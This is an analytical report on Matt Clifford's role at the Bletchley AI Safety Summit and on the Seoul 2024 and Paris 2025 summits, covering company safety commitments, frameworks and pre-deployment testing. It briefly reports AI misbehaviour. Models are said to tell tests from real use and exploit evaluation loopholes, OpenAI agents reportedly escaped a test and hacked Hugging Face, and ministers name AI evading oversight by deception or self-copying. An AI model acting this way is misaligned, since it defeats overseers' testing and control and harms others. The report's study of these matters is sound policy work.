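# Matt Clifford and the AI summits after Bletchley: Seoul 2024 and Paris 2025

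## What Clifford helped set up at Bletchley, and what the next summits were for

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to handle advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Meetings in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed, none with the word "safety" in its title.

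Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, helped prepare the Bletchley summit. He was then chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people found technology companies, and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research agency. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised the summit in June 2023 and convened it. In August he appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as his representatives. Their task was to rally the leading AI countries, companies and experts before the autumn, according to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*.

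Clifford's post had always been meant to end with the Bletchley summit. On 8 November, six days after the summit closed, he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Friday would be his last day, according to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023). Near the end of the hearing, he apologised that he had to catch a train to hand over to the French negotiating team. He therefore did not organise Seoul or Paris in that role, but he left an account of what Bletchley had produced and what the next meetings ought to do with it.

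### The case for a summit on safety

Clifford based his argument on the models he expected in 2024. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He told the committee that the next generation would have 10 to 100 times that investment. Higher spending had so far produced more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict which capabilities they would gain. Shortly before the summit, in *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House, he had written that he worried most that AI could help hostile people design and use biological and cyber weapons, and that governments had no shared understanding of such risks.

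He gave the MPs a fairly wide definition of safety, which covered what powerful systems can do, who gets to use them, and whether their actions match what their users intended. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed him on whether unacceptable bias in an AI system counted as a safety risk. Clifford said that it did, but that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk.

Clifford, when asked what the summit had achieved, said the organisers would probably have settled in the summer for getting AI safety onto the international agenda. He then listed four more substantial outcomes: the Bletchley Declaration, a report on the state of the science, an agreement on testing, and a commitment to hold two more summits.

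### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Clifford called it the first shared statement of what frontier AI is, which the countries had disagreed on before the negotiations. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies the term to highly capable general-purpose models "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to some narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The term commonly means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

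The signatories saw two main sources of danger in such models, deliberate misuse and failures of human control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They agreed to build a common scientific understanding of the risks, and that each country would develop policies in proportion to them, with more openness from developers, better evaluation methods and more expertise inside government.

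Clifford told the committee that the Declaration was a communiqué and created no formal obligations. The countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they expected their approaches to differ with national circumstances and law. The text has no targets, and the only date in it is 2024, when the countries promised to meet again, so a government could do very little and still maintain that it had kept to the Declaration.

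### Testing before release, and who took part

Clifford thought the testing agreement was a huge step forward. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Until then, the companies had done nearly all of this testing themselves. In his magazine article, Clifford wrote that governments could not let the companies "mark their own homework", a phrase Sunak also used at the summit.

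He gave the committee two reasons. First, a private company does not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before release, which he considered responsible, but it had mostly used its own staff. Second, companies could not be relied on to wait that long again. OpenAI had lost little by waiting because it was the only significant company with a chatbot of this kind. With competitors in the market, a company that delayed a release for testing would lose customers it could have had in that time.

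Clifford said that under the agreement, nine companies would work with governments, including their national security bodies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers added Mistral, a French developer of open models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford hoped that anyone building close to the frontier would eventually join.

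The published terms are weaker than Clifford's account of them. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, that governments acknowledged an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, and that the participants agreed tests should happen both before and after deployment. It includes no promise by any company to hand over an unreleased model, no minimum level of access, and no penalty for refusing access. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, is closer to Clifford's version. It records that the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and that the UK welcomed their commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February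 2025) test before release. Clifford told the committee that the agreement was not a law and that in theory the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

He was more exact about what testers would need, saying that governments should be able to examine a model in whatever form the public would receive it. For a chatbot, access through the chat window would be enough. If the developer planned to release the whole model openly, testers needed the whole model, and if customers could fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), the tests had to cover that too. The institute was not asking for model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Its existing agreements with companies also kept testers' questions out of the training of future models, so that a search for dangerous knowledge would not teach a model anything. The institute was still negotiating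 detailed access terms with three leading developers, and whether testers had the access they needed became an issue at Seoul.

China had no part in the testing agreement. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked about press reports that had suggested a quarrel, Clifford replied that the organisers had planned two tracks from an early stage. All the countries took part on the first day, which dealt with identifying and reducing risks in general. On the second day, Sunak chaired a session on testing for the companies, the G7 countries and a few close partners (Australia, Singapore and South Korea). The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a separate session for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed on the scientific report. China attended Donelan's session and supported the report.

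Clifford gave two reasons for the split. Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and western ones did not serve customers in China, so each side's governments could deal with their own companies. The testing was also intrusive enough to require shared values and long-standing cooperation on security, which Britain did not have with China.

The point about separate markets is the weaker of the two. Bell observed that the situation could change, and Clifford himself described a further difficulty in the dispute over open-source AI. Opponents of open release regard it as irreversible because nobody can recall a model once it is out. Such a model can reach users in any country, whichever government tested it. The point about trust is stronger, because testers who look for ways to plan a biological attack with a model produce knowledge that states share only with close allies. Clifford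 thought it unlikely that China would ever come under the same testing regime, although he hoped that the standards on each side would converge. Under this design, China agreed to a general statement of risk, but Chinese models were left out of the summit's most practical arrangement.

### Three questions for the later summits

Clifford conceded that it might sound facetious to count two more summits as an achievement. His reason for doing so was the pace of the technology. Investment in AI was growing exponentially, and meetings after six and twelve months would serve as checkpoints. He named three things to ask at them:

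1. Were countries living up to the aspirations of the Bletchley Declaration?
2. Where did the science stand?
3. How successfully had governments and companies carried out pre-deployment testing?

In asking these questions about follow-through, Clifford assumed that the later meetings would keep to Bletchley's subject. Bell asked whether they would. Clifford answered that the choice was up to the hosts, but that Britain had pitched the meetings to South Korea and France as AI safety summits and both had accepted on that basis. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, likewise presented Bletchley as the first in a series of "international safety summits". But no document from Bletchley required a host to put Clifford's questions on the agenda, and no institution was responsible for answering them. The plans for the meetings were also modest. According to the chair's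 summary, South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next full meeting in person a year later.

The same summary also lists eight topics that participants wanted to discuss again. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, at least above certain levels of capability. Others wanted governments to test models during training. The list also included open-source models, election interference and fair access to the benefits of AI. Clifford's three questions are much less demanding, because all three could have favourable answers even if a summit made nothing compulsory.

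Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, judged both the Declaration and the testing agreement "relatively thin on detail". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he still thought the summit worthwhile, mainly because a working group of policymakers now existed and would meet again. He was less sure that they agreed on the problem. Some participants feared human extinction, others, notably Meta's representatives, saw mostly benefits, and a middle group, in which Martin placed himself, preferred to tackle a range of separate, manageable dangers. He expected this dispute to decide where governments put their limited effort. Clifford had also told the committee that there was no settled view of how broadly to define "safety", and that countries without frontier companies were asking where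 they fitted in, which left plenty of room for a host with different priorities to change the agenda.

### The scientific report

A separate "State of the Science" report would address Clifford's second question. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support it, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the authors would summarise existing research on frontier AI without making policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Clifford compared the plan, with some hesitation, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

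He expected experts nominated by the participating countries to supply the science and a small secretariat to write it up. In practice, an independent team of writers under Bengio had full control of the content, and the national nominees advised. Governments were therefore involved in the report but could not veto it.

Bell worried that such a report would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford replied that the organisers had pushed for a summit after six months for that reason. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was ready for Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025, just before Paris. Ninety-six experts contributed to it, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the advisory panel.

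Bell's worry still proved sound. Work on the full edition stopped on 5 December 2024, and before it appeared OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had scored well above earlier results in programming and in abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio had to add a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks. Later in 2025 the team began to publish updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered capabilities in October, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards in November.

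The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts took part. The panel drew on the same countries as the year before except the United States, whose 2025 nominee had come from its Department of Commerce. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid overlap with a new United Nations scientific panel. The report that came out of the Bletchley summit therefore no longer covered bias, which Clifford had accepted as a safety risk in 2023.

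Their findings also bear on his question about testing. During 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, so testing had some influence on what companies released. But reliable testing had become harder. Models more often distinguished a test from real use and exploited loopholes in the evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In November 2023 Clifford had treated access to the models as the main thing governments needed to secure, but by 2026 a government could have access and still be unable to trust the test results.

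## Seoul, May 2024: what AI companies promised and what they did

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Most of the meetings were online, as the organisers had planned at Bletchley, though China sent representatives in person. The hosts also widened the agenda. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, lists three priorities, which were safety, innovation and inclusivity (a fair share of AI's benefits). The most concrete result was still a set of safety promises from AI companies.

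### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On the first day the two governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All nine companies in the Bletchley testing agreement signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, IBM from the United States, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. The testing agreement had included no Chinese company.

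Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, apparently Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records additions on that date.

The signatories' central promise was to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, meaning an account of how the company will find, measure and limit severe risks from its models. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy, has three intended outcomes and eight numbered promises. The first five promises concern the management of risk:

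- **I.** Assess a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and check whether a model has reached them.
- **III.** Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.
- **IV.** Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
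- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all of this.

Under the second outcome, accountability, companies promise to assign roles and resources for the work (VI). Under the third, transparency, they promise to report publicly on how they carry out their commitments (VII) and explain what part outsiders play in checking them (VIII). The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do.

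Promise IV's rule for stopping depends on a threshold that each company sets for itself. The company also measures the model against the threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Its home government should have a say in the threshold "as appropriate". The only real constraint on the choice is a sentence at the end, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The text specifies no capability or level of risk that applies to every company, so two companies could release equally dangerous models and only the one with the stricter framework would have broken its promise.

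The promises also let companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and withhold commercially sensitive information. Under Promise VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company could honour it by reporting that none do.

The commitments define a company's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for most of the leading developers is the United States. No signatory promised at Seoul to let the British institute test anything. Under promise I, companies should merely consider the results of outside evaluations, again "as appropriate".

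### One threshold, from definition to action

OpenAI's framework shows how such a threshold works. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the framework's second version at length. OpenAI tracks three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

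OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. The company tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, OpenAI must secure the model during development and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

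OpenAI rates a model Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if it does not plan to release it.

On paper this meets promises II to IV, because the threshold describes an ability and reaching it has a consequence. But OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful" or "sufficiently" with numbers, and it decides when the model meets either description. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, adds that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group and that the framework lets the company adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

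In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. If the second version's definitions still applied, OpenAI could release a model with that rating, but it had to put safeguards in place earlier and satisfy itself that they were adequate.

### What the governments agreed

The companies' promises set no common threshold. Governments could have set one, and at Seoul they said they would try. They agreed on three texts, all of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

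The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". They also signed an annex on AI safety science, in which they expressed a shared ambition to build an international research network and to exchange test methods and information about models where appropriate. The same ten countries had discussed testing with the companies at Bletchley.

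On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement with the most specific promise of the three. They planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards, and had the "ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. They said AI could pose such risks if it could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks became severe.

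Shared thresholds would have let outsiders judge whether a company had set its own threshold at a sensible level. But the ministers had stated only an ambition to agree on shared ones, and the Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds.

China's government signed none of the three texts, including the one that promised to define severe risk, although it had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. According to the UK government, Chinese representatives took part in the second day's talks on safety. A Chinese company also joined the promises on risk management.

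### Who published a framework

The companies' deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. METR counted twelve by March 2025 and the same number in December. This suggests that the deadline prompted willing companies to act, but that the rest felt little pressure once it had passed.

Ten of the twelve companies that published frontier safety frameworks were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. Six signatories had no framework on the running list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

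Publishing a framework is the easiest promise to check and to keep. Promise IV covers both development and deployment, but in its December comparison METR found that only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia only for development, and Cohere for neither. In February, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had applied a stricter test and found that ten of the first 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though METR lists both as having published frameworks.

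*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. This is a harsh standard for a young field, as the study acknowledges. It is fairer to compare companies with what their competitors already promise. A company that copied the best of its competitors' practices on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is a central part of promise II.

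Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the transparency promises it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The commitments set no deadline for such reports, so Google could defend itself on the wording. The parliamentarians had the stronger point about the purpose, because a safety report published after a model's release comes too late to help outsiders judge beforehand whether releasing it is wise.

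By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, two of the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral and Zhipu, still had not published a framework. Two other major Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed the commitments.

The institute found that four leading companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, had meanwhile weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, for instance, had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider a pause, depending on its competitors. It made the change in version 3.0 of its framework, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026.

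The commitments allow companies to revise their frameworks. But under promise IV, a company that cannot keep a risk below its own threshold is supposed to stop, with no exception for what competitors are doing. A pause that depends on rivals is hard to reconcile with that.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the grades somewhat, but it matters less for the finding about competitors, because Stelling and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that several frameworks measured risk relative to other companies. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own controls, but the company had not published the framework it had promised.

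### Testing before release

The Seoul commitments did not change the Bletchley testing agreement, which had started badly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that four major developers had agreed to give the British institute access before release, but three had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough, given the problems with access, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

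Access later improved enough that a missed test made the news. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to approved American organisations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company had declined to submit the model to the British institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. OpenAI let the institute test Astra at about the same time.

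Two weeks later, Politico and Bloomberg reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the White House had done so "because they're American companies", and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The request probably explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic declined to comment and has not confirmed this.

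On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its early access after work with Washington. He was "very confident" about the latest models but conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

In 2026 the pressure on the testing agreement came from an allied government, the United States, rather than from the commercial competition Clifford had expected. Better terms with the companies would not have solved this problem, because a British agreement with an American company cannot bind the White House.

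### Voluntary promises and later law

Voluntary promises were arguably a good way to start. The companies signed within seven months of Bletchley, far sooner than most parliaments could have passed a law on such a new subject. The promises also applied across borders, beyond the reach of any single legislature. Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had joined, given how differently the two countries regulate technology. Written promises also give outsiders a standard to measure companies against. Because Mistral signed the commitments, outsiders can call its lack of a framework a broken promise and not just a business decision.

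The text sets no penalty for breaking a promise and creates no body to hear complaints, so Mistral and Zhipu could miss the deadline by more than a year and remain signatories. The record suggests that voluntary promises are a decent way to get companies to write things down. They are much weaker when keeping one could mean falling behind a competitor, which is when promise IV would matter most.

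Two later laws imposed some of the same duties. One, the EU's AI Act, applies them to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code is stricter about thresholds than the Seoul text because companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

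California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, goes further on enforcement. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The law also lets developers set their own thresholds, so a company with a loosely worded framework is less likely to be fined than one that makes precise promises.

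In Britain the commitments were still voluntary in September 2026. That month Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had questioned Clifford in 2023, wrote to Narayan about an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or planned to legislate.

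## Paris, February 2025: the turn from safety to action

The third summit met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it and co-chaired it with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. Britain had pitched the meeting to France as another AI safety summit, but Macron's government named it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI.

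### What France changed

The Bletchley organisers had limited attendance to 100 people from about 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris. Caroli notes that the larger attendance made agreement much harder but suited another French aim, attracting interest and money to the country's AI industry.

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. He expected at least €50 billion of it to come from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield. France's nuclear power stations were part of the offer, because data centres need a lot of electricity. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for the whole EU. Companies and investors had pledged three quarters of that money.

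The programme had five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Delegates discussed the new International AI Safety Report in a back room, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended and wrote *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a personal commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He adds that participating organisations held hastily arranged presentations on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

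Caroli gives much the same account as Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose tone readers might discount because he belongs to the community that felt pushed aside. She counted around 100 side events over some ten days, several of them about loss of human control over AI, but found that no company presented its safety framework at the summit itself. The companies used the stage to show new products. Their frameworks were due on the day the summit opened, so Paris was the obvious place to compare them. The hosts could have held a session comparing them on the main programme without anyone's agreement, and it would have partly answered Clifford's questions about follow-through.

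### What the Paris statement contains

The summit's main text was the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without a concentrated market
- good effects on work and jobs
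- environmental sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

The practical steps were fairly small. Nine governments, among them France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. They also backed Current AI, a new foundation with a $400 million endowment for shared datasets and open-source tools. The signatories wanted a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and they welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use.

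One short paragraph of the text covers safety. In it, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. The text does not mention frontier AI, the International AI Safety Report, pre-deployment testing, biological or cyber weapons, or loss of control. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose shared risk thresholds before Paris, but these did not appear, and the signatories did not explain what had happened to them or set a new date.

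The number of countries that signed varies by source. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. An earlier press copy, Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries, but it lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs.

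China signed. Six of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United States.

The Times, cited by Ó hÉigeartaigh, reported that the US had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published text mentions the last two repeatedly but never mentions existential risk. The hosts had apparently chosen to leave out extreme risks regardless of what the US wanted. A draft had leaked by the first morning, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that it already made only the most cursory allusion to Bletchley's aims.

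### Vance's case for opportunity

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave his first foreign speech at the summit. He told the leaders he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His main argument was that hasty legislation could kill an industry that was just taking off.

His examples came from EU law. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, forced American companies towards censorship. He argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, made selling in Europe so complicated that small companies on both sides of the Atlantic gave up. He said the United States intended to keep its lead in AI and would work with partners on its own terms, but not with authoritarian regimes that "weaponize AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda", which Caroli took as a hint at China.

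Vance's point about small companies is a serious one, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over many more customers. A badly designed rule can therefore protect the firms it was meant to restrain. But neither of his examples concerns the dangers discussed at Bletchley, since one law deals with online content and the other with personal data. The summits had also produced no regulation, only voluntary promises. Someone could agree with everything Vance said about European law and still want governments to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. His own administration later wanted something similar when it asked to examine new American models before the British testers did.

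Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes challenged Bletchley's design more directly. If the United States considered any cooperation with such governments on AI a mistake, even China's limited part in the summits was in doubt.

### Why Britain did not sign

Britain had started the series, so its refusal drew more comment than most. On the day, a spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said discussions were continuing and Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The government then said it had refused because the summit statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security.

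The government gave its fullest explanation five months later, in a letter dated 24 July from a minister, Baroness Twycross, to Lord Effingham, who had raised the matter in the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) repeated both reasons almost word for word. She added that Britain "agreed with much of" the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. She also restated the government's ambition to legislate on AI.

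The Paris statement's text is consistent with the security reason. At Bletchley the countries had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and the Paris statement has no equivalent passage. A footnote in the Élysée's copy limits the statement to civil uses of AI, but this does little to explain why Britain didn't sign. According to the same footnote, previous summits took the same approach, and Britain had signed their declarations.

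Britain's complaint about practical clarity is less convincing. The Bletchley Declaration was just as open-ended, and Britain had been its chief promoter. Britain also agreed with most of the Paris text, which was non-binding, so it could have signed and stated its reservations.

A rival explanation is that Starmer did not want to be seen siding with Europe against Washington three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Britain had practical reasons to be careful, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the British institute could test their models only with their cooperation. The British and American governments also withheld their signatures from the same text on the same day.

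Some evidence suggests that Britain was not simply copying Washington. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Britain instead thought the text had too little about security. It also signed a separate agreement on sustainability, one of the subjects that had reportedly put the Americans off. If Britain had only wanted to follow the United States, it would probably have avoided that agreement too, although a side agreement attracts much less notice than a leaders' declaration.

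The public record cannot settle the question. Twycross's letter shows that the government kept to its explanation, but a minister repeating an agreed line is weak evidence of the prime minister's reasons in February. The shared timing doesn't prove influence either. Drafts from the negotiations would be better evidence. If they showed that British officials had proposed wording on security and the French had refused it, the official account would be much stronger. For now, the stated objection to the content seems genuine, but it does not fully explain why Britain refused to sign at all. A wish to avoid a public split with Washington could well have been the deciding factor.

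A few days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits both explanations. Britain had emphasised national security in its reasons for not signing, and the American vice president had just made a point of rejecting the word "safety". Ministers still worried about extreme risks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic", and the institute kept testing new models before release.

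### A lost opportunity or a wider agenda

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", even though his company was among those that stricter rules would affect. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute was also disappointed, and the institute urged countries not to sign the declaration, which it considered vague and unambitious. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that discussion of risk had been "not so much deprioritised as excised", just as company leaders were predicting that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all mental work within a few years. He admitted that he and many colleagues had underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

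There was also a reasonable case for the French approach. Countries without frontier companies had been unsure of their place in the Bletchley agenda, and Paris gave them a larger one. Modi called for everyone to have access to AI, especially in poorer countries. Christy Hoffman, head of the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, warned that productivity gains could turn AI into another "engine of inequality". Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, acknowledged that AI's environmental path was unsustainable. People were already living with some of these effects in 2025, whereas human extinction was a forecast, which speakers dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

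That dismissal was too quick. Extinction was only one of the dangers discussed at Bletchley, and concern about biological weapons soon affected how companies released their models.

The defence based on present harms is better, but it justifies a wider programme and does not explain why the hosts dropped the follow-up to Bletchley. A meeting with five tracks and 1,000 participants had room for both present harms and the follow-up. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of current harms "notably muted", and the statement's steps on jobs and energy are mostly further study. Paris did deliver investment, with pledges for France alone worth more than 250 times the endowment of Current AI.

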